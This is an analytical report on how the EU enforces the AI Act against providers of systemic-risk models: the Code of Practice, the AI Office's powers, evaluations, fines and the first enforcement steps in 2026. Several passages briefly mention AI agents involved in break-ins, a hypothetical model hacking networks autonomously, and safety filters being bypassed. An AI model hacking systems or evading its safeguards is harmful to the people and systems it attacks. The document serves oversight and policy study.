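The Code is unenforceable on its own, but the duties to evaluate and secure models, mitigate risks and report incidents come from Article 55 of the AI Act. These duties apply to every provider of a systemic-risk model, and the Commission can fine providers that breach them. The Code is evidence of what the duties require.

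Britain's Highway Code works similarly. Breaking one of its advisory rules is not an offence in itself, but a court can consider the breach when deciding whether someone drove carelessly.

The strength of this reply depends on the Measure. Where the Code closely follows Article 55, the Commission can use it to fill in a number or a method. A company has more room to argue that the Code demands more than the Act requires where Article 55 has little detail.

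| What the Code requires | Closest duty in Article 55 | What a company could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Report without undue delay | How many days are too many |
| Use state-of-the-art evaluations | Evaluate with tools that reflect the state of the art | Which methods meet that standard |
| Protect the model against capable criminal groups | Ensure adequate cybersecurity | Which attackers it must withstand |
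| Hold back a model if its risks are unacceptable | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Whether mitigation can require delaying a release, and at what level of risk |
| Promote a healthy risk culture | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Whether the Act covers company culture at all |

The critics are therefore partly right about the fourth row. If a company sets a lax limit on risk and keeps to it, the Commission has to show that the limit was too lax to satisfy Article 55, and neither text gives a figure it can rely on.

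The European Commission can make such disputes easier to resolve by explaining what the Code means, as it did in its October 2026 report on Commitment 8. Such an explanation helps establish what a signatory promised, but it cannot turn a promise about company organisation into a legal duty that Article 55 does not contain.

A purely voluntary agreement has no legal duties behind it. In September 2026, American technology executives signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves after a meeting at the White House, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). If a company breaks such an accord, a regulator can act only under a separate law.

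### California's SB 53

In September 2025, California put comparable duties directly into statute with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. As enacted, it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

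California and EU law differ mainly in how they treat a company's departure from its own safety framework. In California, a large developer that does not follow its framework breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state can prove a violation by comparing what the company wrote with what it did. In the EU, the Commission must also show that the departure breached Article 55.

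California's SB 53 is easier to enforce against a company that breaks its own framework, but it lets companies decide how strict their frameworks are. A developer that promises little and keeps its promise can comply. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks whatever their frameworks contain, which gives a regulator more grounds to act against a company whose framework is too weak. The EU's fines can also be much larger, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

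## Who enforces the rules

Only the European Commission can enforce the duties that the AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models. *Article 88*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" over these duties and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national regulator cannot fine a company for failing to assess a model's systemic risks, even if the company has its European headquarters in the regulator's country.

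The AI Office is legally a function of the Commission, not a separate body, under the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*. Any reference to the Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. Officials in the Office read Model Reports and question companies, but the Commission is responsible for any decision to fine a company.

*Recital 162* of the AI Act cites "centralised Union expertise" as the reason for having the European Commission enforce the rules. A few companies develop the most capable models and offer them across the EU. If 27 national regulators each investigated the same model, they would repeat one another's work and might reach different conclusions.

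### Other bodies with a role

Several other bodies can advise the Commission, prompt it to act or review what it has done.

| Body | What it can do about a systemic-risk model | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Board (member states) | Advise, and give an opinion on whether a code is adequate | Open or block a case |
| Scientific panel | Send the AI Office a qualified alert, and help with evaluations | Make the Office act |
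| National authorities | Ask the Commission to use its powers | Enforce Articles 53 and 55 |
| Downstream companies | Complain to the Commission about a model's provider | Demand an investigation |
| EU courts | Annul a decision, or change a fine | Start a case |

The scientific panel has the strongest position of the outside bodies. It has 60 independent experts and had just held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The European Union requires at least a simple majority for an alert, or 31 votes if all 60 experts count.

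The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to process it, as set out in Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). It can ask for more information before it decides, and it can close the alert without taking action. The panel cannot demand documents from a provider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can request them on the panel's behalf where this is necessary and proportionate.

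National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model if their own work requires it. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the underlying model, the AI Office must supply that information.

### The same harmful app, built by two companies

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system for this purpose, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result.

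Suppose company A has developed a systemic-risk model and offers an image app built on it. Users discover that a simple request makes the app undress people in photographs. The AI Office supervises both the model and the app because company A developed both.

Now suppose an unrelated Dutch company, B, builds the same app on A's model. A national authority enforces the ban against B, while the Commission remains responsible for supervising the model. B blames A's model for having weak safeguards, and A replies that B switched off the filters that came with the model.

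The national authority can act against B's app but has no power over A. The Commission can examine A's model, but the ban applies only to AI systems. To act against A, the Commission would have to show that A had breached a duty on models, for instance by giving B poor documentation or failing to mitigate a systemic risk. The documentation might be easier to challenge, because intimate images of adults are not among the Code's four specified risks.

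The authority could ask the Commission to investigate A's model. The AI Office's separate duty to share information might not help, because it concerns high-risk systems and this app is prohibited.

Small changes to the facts can move the app from one supervisor to the other. The Commission supervises the model in every case below.

| Who offers the app | Who supervises the app |
|---|---|
| Company A | AI Office |
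| Another company in A's group | AI Office |
| Company B, as a separate app | National authority |
| Company B, as part of a very large online platform | AI Office |
| Company B, after retraining the model so heavily that it becomes the provider of a new one | Probably the AI Office, since B now provides both |
| Company A, as part of a toy covered by EU safety law | National authority |

Which authority enforces the rules also depends on who uses the system. If an unrelated photo studio uses A's app to make such images, a national authority deals with the studio and the AI Office deals with A.

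### What the Omnibus changed

The original Act already let the AI Office supervise products whose provider had also developed the model they run on. The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of these products and extended its authority to cases where the product and model come from different companies in the same group, so a provider can't change its supervisor by moving a product into a subsidiary. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 for the text, with 174 abstentions.

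The Omnibus also gave the Office authority over AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, the services under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA). It left several areas to national authorities, even where the same company makes both the model and the product. These include critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide.

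The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). ChatGPT therefore falls under the AI Office both because of this designation and because OpenAI also developed its models. A separate Commission team enforces the Digital Services Act against ChatGPT. Böswald recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments.

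That may be difficult, because the Omnibus's recitals allow information obtained under one law to be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the DSA team found evidence in OpenAI's documents that it had tested a model poorly, the AI Office might have to request the same documents again.

National authorities can ask the AI Office to act on a product it supervises, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will. They make the request through their country's single contact point. Gao reported that only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

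The Office also has more intrusive powers over products than over models. When it investigates a product, the Office can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary. The Act's provisions on models allow the Commission to demand documents and access to the model but do not mention searching offices.

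If a company makes both the model and the product, an inspection of the product could turn up evidence about the model. The Omnibus says such information may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Act includes the duties on models, so the Commission could probably use the evidence. The company would object that the Office had used its powers over products to get around the limits on its powers over models, and the EU courts would have to decide.

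### Staff and money

The published staff figures differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had told Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reported that most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

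The Office was much smaller a few months before the duties on models began in August 2025. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, some 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 150. Voss wanted over 200 people working on the EU's rules.

There is a similar gap in funding. The British institute began with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute has no equivalent of the AI Act to enforce, so it can spend its money on research and testing, while the Office has more work to do with less money. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025.

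The Office was also slow to fill its top scientific post. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, the Centre for Future Generations complained that the Office had neither a lead scientific adviser nor a head of its safety unit more than 100 days after its creation. By the end of July 2026, the adviser was Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems.

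Suppose, for illustration, that ten providers each release three systemic-risk models a year, and that three officials need a month to examine each Model Report. That would take 90 person-months, about a fifth of the 432 that the unit's 36 people have in a year. The unit could read every report carefully, but it would also have to handle updates, incident reports and its own tests. A dispute with one large company could take up much of the remaining time.

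The Act lets the Commission add capacity by appointing outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Claude Mythos Preview. Even when outsiders run the tests, officials have to decide what to test and whether the results amount to a breach.

MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the Office planned in November 2025 to hire 53 more people. They would help centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies develop AI systems under supervision. Not all of them would work on models, and the Omnibus has since given the Office more products to supervise.

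Eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), by the Czech site AI Founders. AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective until then and to depend mostly on complaints. This is plausible for ordinary products, but the Office could watch every provider of systemic-risk models because there are so few.

The Omnibus promises the Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's annual budget. Under the DSA, the largest platforms pay a yearly fee towards the cost of their own supervision, but the AI Act has no such fee for model providers. The Office can recover its costs in cases about products that break the rules, but not the cost of reading Model Reports from companies that comply.

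### Independence and political pressure

The Commission also funds AI research and infrastructure and negotiates trade agreements for the whole EU. Most developers of the leading models are American, and a large fine on one of them could complicate tariff talks or discourage investment in Europe. The Commission therefore has reasons to hesitate that are unrelated to the evidence.

The AI Office has to promote AI as well as police it. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* lists six units. One deals with regulation and compliance and another with AI safety. The other four cover robotics, health, innovation policy and AI for the good of society. On the day the Commission presented its enforcement team, ChinaTechNews' *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) described the team as part of a strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition.

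There is good evidence of political pressure on the law as a whole. According to EDRi's *Open letter*, 52 organisations, experts and academics wrote to the Commission in 2025 about growing pressure to suspend or delay the Act. The Omnibus later delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but not those for models. The American government had also accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code.

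The New York Times reported in September 2026 that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement. According to the same article, as summarised by Uuk, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not yet decided whether to regulate AI more strictly. They worried about the economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow.

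Some politicians instead want stronger enforcement. Voss, a member of von der Leyen's party, complained after the Hugging Face incident that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Virkkunen has acknowledged Washington's opposition to international AI rules but said that the EU will keep enforcing its own.

None of these episodes shows a politician stopping a case against a particular model provider. But outsiders would find it hard to detect such interference, because a case the Commission never opens leaves little public trace.

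A separate agency would not negotiate trade or hand out investment, so it would have less reason to go easy on a company to protect either. The Act already requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently. It also has an independent body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversee the EU's own use of AI. It seems odd to hold the enforcer with power over the largest companies to a weaker standard of independence.

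Defenders of the present arrangement can point out that the Commission has enforced competition law against large American companies for decades, and that the EU fined big technology companies billions of euros in the week before the Commission's powers over AI models began. The commissioners also answer to Parliament, which can dismiss the whole Commission. An agency's staff would be less directly accountable to elected politicians, even though they would be judging how much risk the public should bear.

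EU case law also makes it harder to have an agency enforce the rules. Since a 1958 judgment known as *Meroni*, the EU courts have limited how much discretion legislators can give an agency, and deciding whether a company has done enough about a catastrophic risk takes a great deal of discretion. Legislators would have to define an agency's powers more tightly than Article 55 does, or leave the final decision to the Commission.

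The argument for an agency is convincing when it comes to trade, but an agency would still depend on the EU budget, and creating one would require new legislation and probably take years. A fee on model providers could give the AI Office a steadier income much sooner. The Commission could also publish its reasons whenever it rejected a recommendation from the Office's safety staff to open a case. This would make political interference easier to see but would not prevent it.

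### How outsiders can raise a concern

At the end of July 2026, the Commission opened a complaint tool for the public, a channel for downstream companies and a tool for whistleblowers. It promises to treat submissions confidentially.

The public can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* to complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. For example, someone could use it to report that ChatGPT uses a banned form of manipulation, but not that OpenAI skipped a risk assessment for the underlying model.

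The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers the duties on models, but only companies that have built an AI system on another company's model can use it. They must email a signed form explaining why they qualify and giving enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. They can write in any official EU language. These companies know the model well, but many depend on its provider and may be reluctant to sign a complaint.

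The whistleblower tool is for people who work with providers of models or AI systems. It is probably the most valuable channel for enforcing the Safety and Security chapter, because employees may be the only people who know that a company ignored a test result or left it out of a Model Report.

| Who raises the concern | Subject | What the AI Office must do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A model | Process a complete alert within two weeks |
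| National authority | A model | No deadline in the Act |
| National authority | A product the Office supervises | Reply within four months |
| Downstream company | A model | No deadline in the Act |
| Member of the public | A product the Office supervises | Take the complaint into account |

A researcher or campaign group that suspects a breach of Article 55 may have an indirect route to the Commission. Under the general right to complain, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, anyone can report a breach of the Act to "the relevant market surveillance authority". artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests that this could mean the authority in the complainant's own country, even if the complaint concerns a model. The authority must take the complaint into account and could then ask the Commission to act. But it can do so only if it needs the Commission's help with its own tasks, so it might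 refuse.

### Whether private parties can sue

Nobody can sue a provider just for breaking the Code, and the AI Act does not give individuals a right to compensation. But Article 85 leaves other legal remedies intact, and the Code might be relevant in court under some of them.

Under EU consumer law, a company misleads consumers if it advertises that it is bound by a code and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in that code, provided this is likely to influence their decisions. A signatory that advertised its commitment to the Code but failed to report serious incidents to the AI Office could be vulnerable to a claim under this law. A promise to take "appropriate" measures would probably be too vague to count as a firm commitment. A court would also have to accept that the law covers the Code.

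Someone harmed by an AI product could claim under the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. These rules let a court presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that harm. To use this presumption, the claimant would have to show a breach of the AI Act, not just the Code.

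Consumer organisations can bring group actions over breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers. It is unclear whether they could bring one over a breach of Article 55, because the Commission has exclusive power to enforce that article. A provider would argue that this rules out private claims. A consumer group could reply that the Commission's power is exclusive only for public enforcement, so courts can still hear private claims.

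A simpler option for business customers is to ask a provider to promise in their contract that it will follow the Code, and to sue for breach if it does not. Few small companies could get a leading developer to agree to this.

Companies can go to the EU courts to challenge Commission decisions addressed to them. Anyone else usually has to show that a decision affects them directly and individually, which would be difficult for a member of the public worried about a model's risks. Some members of Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to the AI Act.

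## How an investigation runs, from first request to fine

Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act let the Commission demand documents from a model's provider, test the model, take it off the market and fine the provider. The rules for testing and fining are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) (the Implementing Regulation). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers took effect.

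As of early December 2026, the Commission is publicly known to have used only one of these powers, the power to request information. An invented case shows how the others would work. Suppose a provider with a yearly turnover of €20 billion releases a systemic-risk model in January 2027. In its Model Report, the provider concludes that the model cannot carry out a cyberattack without an expert's help. In March, university researchers connect the model to common hacking tools, and it breaks into several practice networks by itself.

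### Questions to the company

The AI Office would probably start by talking to the company. The European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers "a first tool of choice". The Act also lets the Office open a "structured dialogue" before it formally requests information, access or measures.

If talks do not settle the matter, the Commission can send a formal request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask for the documents the company drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Here it might ask for the logs of the company's hacking tests and a list of the tools its testers gave the model. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The company's lawyers may answer, but the company is responsible for any mistakes.

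The Commission can fine a company for a false or missing answer even if its model turns out to be safe. In practice, it seems to give companies a second chance. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine.

Mätzler reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can be fined for a misleading reply to a "simple" request, but not for leaving it unanswered. Article 101 of the AI Act does not treat simple requests differently, so a provider that ignored one would avoid a fine only if the Commission chose not to impose it.

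### Testing the model

Suppose the company replies that the researchers' networks were unrealistic, and the AI Office cannot tell from its logs who is right. *Article 92* of the AI Act then allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. It can do so if the information it has gathered is not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel.

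The Act mentions access through an API and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Implementing Regulation specifies what this can include:

- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model;
- any level of access that the company gives its own employees.

The Commission must set out in a decision what access it wants and by when, and that access must suit the evaluation's aims. To repeat the researchers' experiment, testers might need only an API to a version without filters, fast enough for long tasks. To find out how easily someone could train the model to stop refusing requests, they would need the weights or a way to fine-tune them. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help them judge how well the company protects the model from theft. Such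 access partly makes up for the lack of an explicit power to search a model provider's offices.

The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record the tests, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A company that could read the test questions could train its next model to answer them. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, objected in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that logs are essential to the security that Article 55 requires. It suggested controlled test environments instead.

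Both concerns are reasonable. If nobody kept logs, a thief who got hold of the testers' credentials might leave no trace. The Commission could run the tests in a separate environment and keep the logs itself, and the words "to the extent necessary" allow for this.

### Independence of outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to test the model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. To judge their independence, it considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as earlier appointments as its evaluator. It also considers contracts with this provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential.

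A recent contract with a developer does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would be hard to apply because many of the people with the most experience testing leading models got it by working with the developers, as METR did with Anthropic.

The provider can send the Commission reasoned observations if it thinks an expert does not meet the Act's criteria. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the observations prove this "manifestly and unequivocally". It may also dismiss an expert whose circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on their independence, or who fails to protect confidential information.

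### Ordering the company to act

Suppose the experts find that the model, with ordinary tools, breaks into a third of well-defended practice networks. *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure that the European Commission can request "where necessary and appropriate".

| Point | Measure | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| (b) | Mitigation of a systemic risk | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level |
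| (c) | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | None |

The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. It must normally give the provider a chance to be heard before making a request. This right comes from the EU's general rules on product supervision, which Article 94 extends to providers of general-purpose models.

Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which sets out the duties on systemic-risk models. The Commission can order a company to write a copyright policy, or order a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the EU, as Article 54 requires. It has no equally clear power to order compliance with the Article 55 duties.

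The omission may be a mistake. Recital 164, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that compliance with "the obligations" should be enforceable through requests for appropriate measures, without excluding Article 55. But a recital cannot create a power that the articles do not grant. Article 91 names Articles 53 and 55 together, so the drafters referred to Article 55 when they wanted to. Article 55, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, describes its duties as "in addition to" those in Articles 53 and 54. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the omission.

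Point (b) requires the Commission to test the model before issuing an order to reduce a systemic risk. Legislators might also have had a sensible reason for wanting this, since such an order can be very expensive to carry out.

The gap makes almost no difference in the hacking case, because the Commission already has its grounds under point (b) from the evaluation. It could require stronger filters, or limit the model's hacking abilities to vetted users. The gap matters more if the company's fault was poor protection of the weights. Better security would also count as mitigation, but the Commission would have to run an evaluation before ordering it.

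Late incident reports are the hardest case. Reporting an incident does not in itself mitigate a risk, so point (b) fits badly, and withdrawing a model over a late report would be disproportionate. The Commission could still fine the company, because Article 101 covers breaches of any relevant provision of the Act, including Article 55.

The Commission can therefore still punish companies, but it loses a way of giving them instructions, which makes violations harder to prove. When a company disobeys a precise order, the Commission only has to compare its order with what the company did. Without an order, it must first prove what a vague duty like "adequate" cybersecurity required.

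### Binding commitments

The company might prefer to offer its own solution. During a structured dialogue about possible measures, it could promise to block hacking tools for unverified users within 30 days and have outside testers check the result. The Commission can then issue a decision that makes these promises binding and declares that it has no further grounds for action. Only providers of systemic-risk models have this option, and their commitments must mitigate a systemic risk at EU level.

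Such a deal can fix a problem faster than a long dispute. It also gives the Commission a precise, legally binding promise, which a signature on the Code does not. But an overworked office might accept too little. In competition cases the Commission must publish the main points of proposed commitments and invite comments before it accepts them, but Article 93 doesn't require this. Outside researchers might therefore get no chance to point out that the promised filter is easy to bypass.

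The Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks a binding commitment, if it gave the Commission incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. It is less clear whether breaking a commitment is itself a ground for a fine. Article 101 covers failure to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, and the company could argue that it offered the measure and the Commission never requested it. The Commission could avoid that argument by fining the company for the original breach of Article 55.

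### Preliminary findings, fine and court review

To impose a fine, the Commission opens formal proceedings. It may have used all its investigative powers by then, so proceedings can open late in a case.

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's answer before deciding. The company has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more time. Its reply may be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence.

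The company also receives the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has named in advance can see the rest of the file unredacted, and they may not share its contents with the company. The Commission may use rivals' Model Reports to show what state-of-the-art testing looks like, and these advisers could check that comparison without revealing a rival's methods to the company.

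If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision. Otherwise it sets the amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and takes into account any commitments under the Code. The company can then go to the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the courts can also review all the Commission's other decisions under the Act. A company would probably ask them to suspend a withdrawal order while the case was pending, because it would find lost customers harder to recover than a fine.

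The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the period, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court. If the company in the example corrected its faulty risk assessment in June 2027, the Commission would have until June 2032. A request for information in June 2030 would extend the deadline to June 2035, and further steps could extend it to June 2037 at most. The model would be long out of date by then, but the Code requires signatories to keep their records for at least ten years after release. Once a fine is final, the Commission normally has another five years to collect it.

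### Interim measures

All this could take years. If a model poses a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including a halt to the model's release, before it opens proceedings. To order them, the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence supports one at first sight.

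CCIA Europe called for this power to be removed. It mainly argued that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements, and that EU law provides for interim measures only against AI systems, not models. The articles on which the Commission based the regulation do require only procedural safeguards and detailed rules on evaluations.

The Commission can reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that interim measures are a faster way to use that power. The 1980 *Camera Care* judgment supports this argument by analogy. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although no provision expressly said so, because it needed them to make its final decisions effective.

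The reply is strongest for a temporary halt to a release, which Article 93 would allow as a final measure. It is weaker for an interim order to carry out a particular duty under Article 55, because of the gap in point (a). CCIA Europe also complained that companies had no right to be heard before an interim order. Article 94 probably gives them that right, but under the rules it refers to, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards in urgent cases.

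### What changed after the consultation

The Commission consulted on a draft of the Implementing Regulation in spring 2026. The table compares CCIA Europe's main requests with the final text.

| Subject | CCIA Europe's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer findings | At least four weeks instead of 14 days, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days, with extensions possible |
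| Length of the answer | Exceptions to the 50-page limit | No exceptions |
| Access to the model | API access preferred, and any access only as a last resort | Weights, code and hosting infrastructure included, if appropriate to the evaluation |
| Logging | No power to have it switched off | Power kept, to the extent necessary |
| Choice of experts | A formal way to object | Reasoned observations allowed |
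| Experts from the scientific panel | No direct appointment | Direct appointment allowed |
| Interim measures | No such power, or at least stronger safeguards | Power kept |
| Reopening a closed case | Only on significant new evidence | Allowed on several grounds, with an open-ended list |
| Limitation period | A pause after each formal step | A fresh start after each formal step |

The industry got more time and a say about experts, but the Commission kept nearly all the powers that CCIA Europe had wanted to remove or narrow.

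The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI, broadly supported the draft. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the institute welcomed the legal certainty the draft would bring and made seven recommendations. It mainly wanted the procedure to allow rigorous, independent evaluations and effective enforcement. The broad access in the final text serves that aim.

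CCIA Europe had a good case for more time. A technical dispute about how to test a model may depend on thousands of test runs, and 21 days is short for a company that may first see the Commission's full evidence at that stage. CCIA Europe's case for treating API access as the normal limit was weaker, because a company can change what an API returns, and officials who could use nothing else would have to trust that they were testing the right model.

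### How large a fine can be

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when that turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
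| €5 billion | €150 million | €150 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The maximum fine is therefore much harsher for a small provider than for a large one. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for small providers, though it requires fines to be proportionate.

Fast growth also lowers the maximum fine relative to a provider's current turnover. If a company's turnover rises from €5 billion to €20 billion in a year, the maximum for a decision in the second year is still €150 million, or 0.75% of that year's turnover. The article does not specify whether "their" turnover includes that of a provider's parent company, which could greatly affect the maximum for an AI developer in a larger group.

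### Whether the threat deters

The maximum fine for the company in the example is €600 million. If the company believes that releasing the model without further testing carries a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost is €150 million. If releasing three months earlier would bring in an extra €400 million in profit, the fine alone gives it no financial reason to wait. The EU sets higher maximum fines elsewhere, at 7% of turnover for banned AI practices and 6% under the Digital Services Act.

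Taking the model off the market could cost the company far more. If it earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, all of it from this model, a ban would cost it €4 billion a year, or about €11 million a day. After 55 days the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine. For any provider with a turnover above €500 million, the break-even point depends only on the share of turnover that would be lost:

days until lost sales equal the maximum fine = 365 × 3% ÷ share of turnover lost

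A share of 10% gives about 110 days, and a share of 30% gives about 37. The real loss would be smaller if customers switched to an older model from the same company.

A ban would also hurt European businesses that had built products on the model, so the Commission would hesitate to impose one for long. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers a recall unlikely but advises software developers to make it easy to swap one model for another. If many did, a ban would hurt these businesses less and the threat of one would be more credible. The power is weaker for open-weight models, because the Commission cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

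The fine is probably enough to make companies answer letters and write their reports. For a large developer in a close race, a short delay to an EU release is a bigger threat than the fine, but only if the Commission is willing to order the delay.

### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first requests in the last week of August 2026, and the first letters almost certainly went out on 24 August. That date comes from Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in dealings with the AI Office. The news site Forkast gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Euractiv had already reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

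More than 30 companies received requests, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Euractiv gives that figure only for the copyright questions, so fewer companies may have been asked about safety. Commissioner Virkkunen did not name the companies but confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models.

Forkast's report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received requests is doubtful. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some. Cornelißen adds that the requests went mainly to companies that had not been in informal contact with the Commission, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

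The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal inquiries. Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about Article 55. On Virkkunen's account, the safety questions covered:

- how a company protects its models and the hardware they run on, so that neither people nor AI can steal them;
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators;
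- what it does with safety recommendations from outside;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

All but the third closely match parts of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which suggests that the AI Office was using the Code as a guide to what Article 55 requires. Borak (2026) had reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the Office was expected to turn to safety and security first.

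### From September to December 2026

On 11 September, after news of further incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", Cornelißen reports. By then ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, apparently with the companies' cooperation rather than as part of a formal evaluation under Article 92.

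The Commission then demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) both reported a dispute over whether the Act covers incidents during testing. The Commission needs the facts to decide whether the Act applies, and a company that refused to answer would still risk a fine if the courts later found that the Act did apply.

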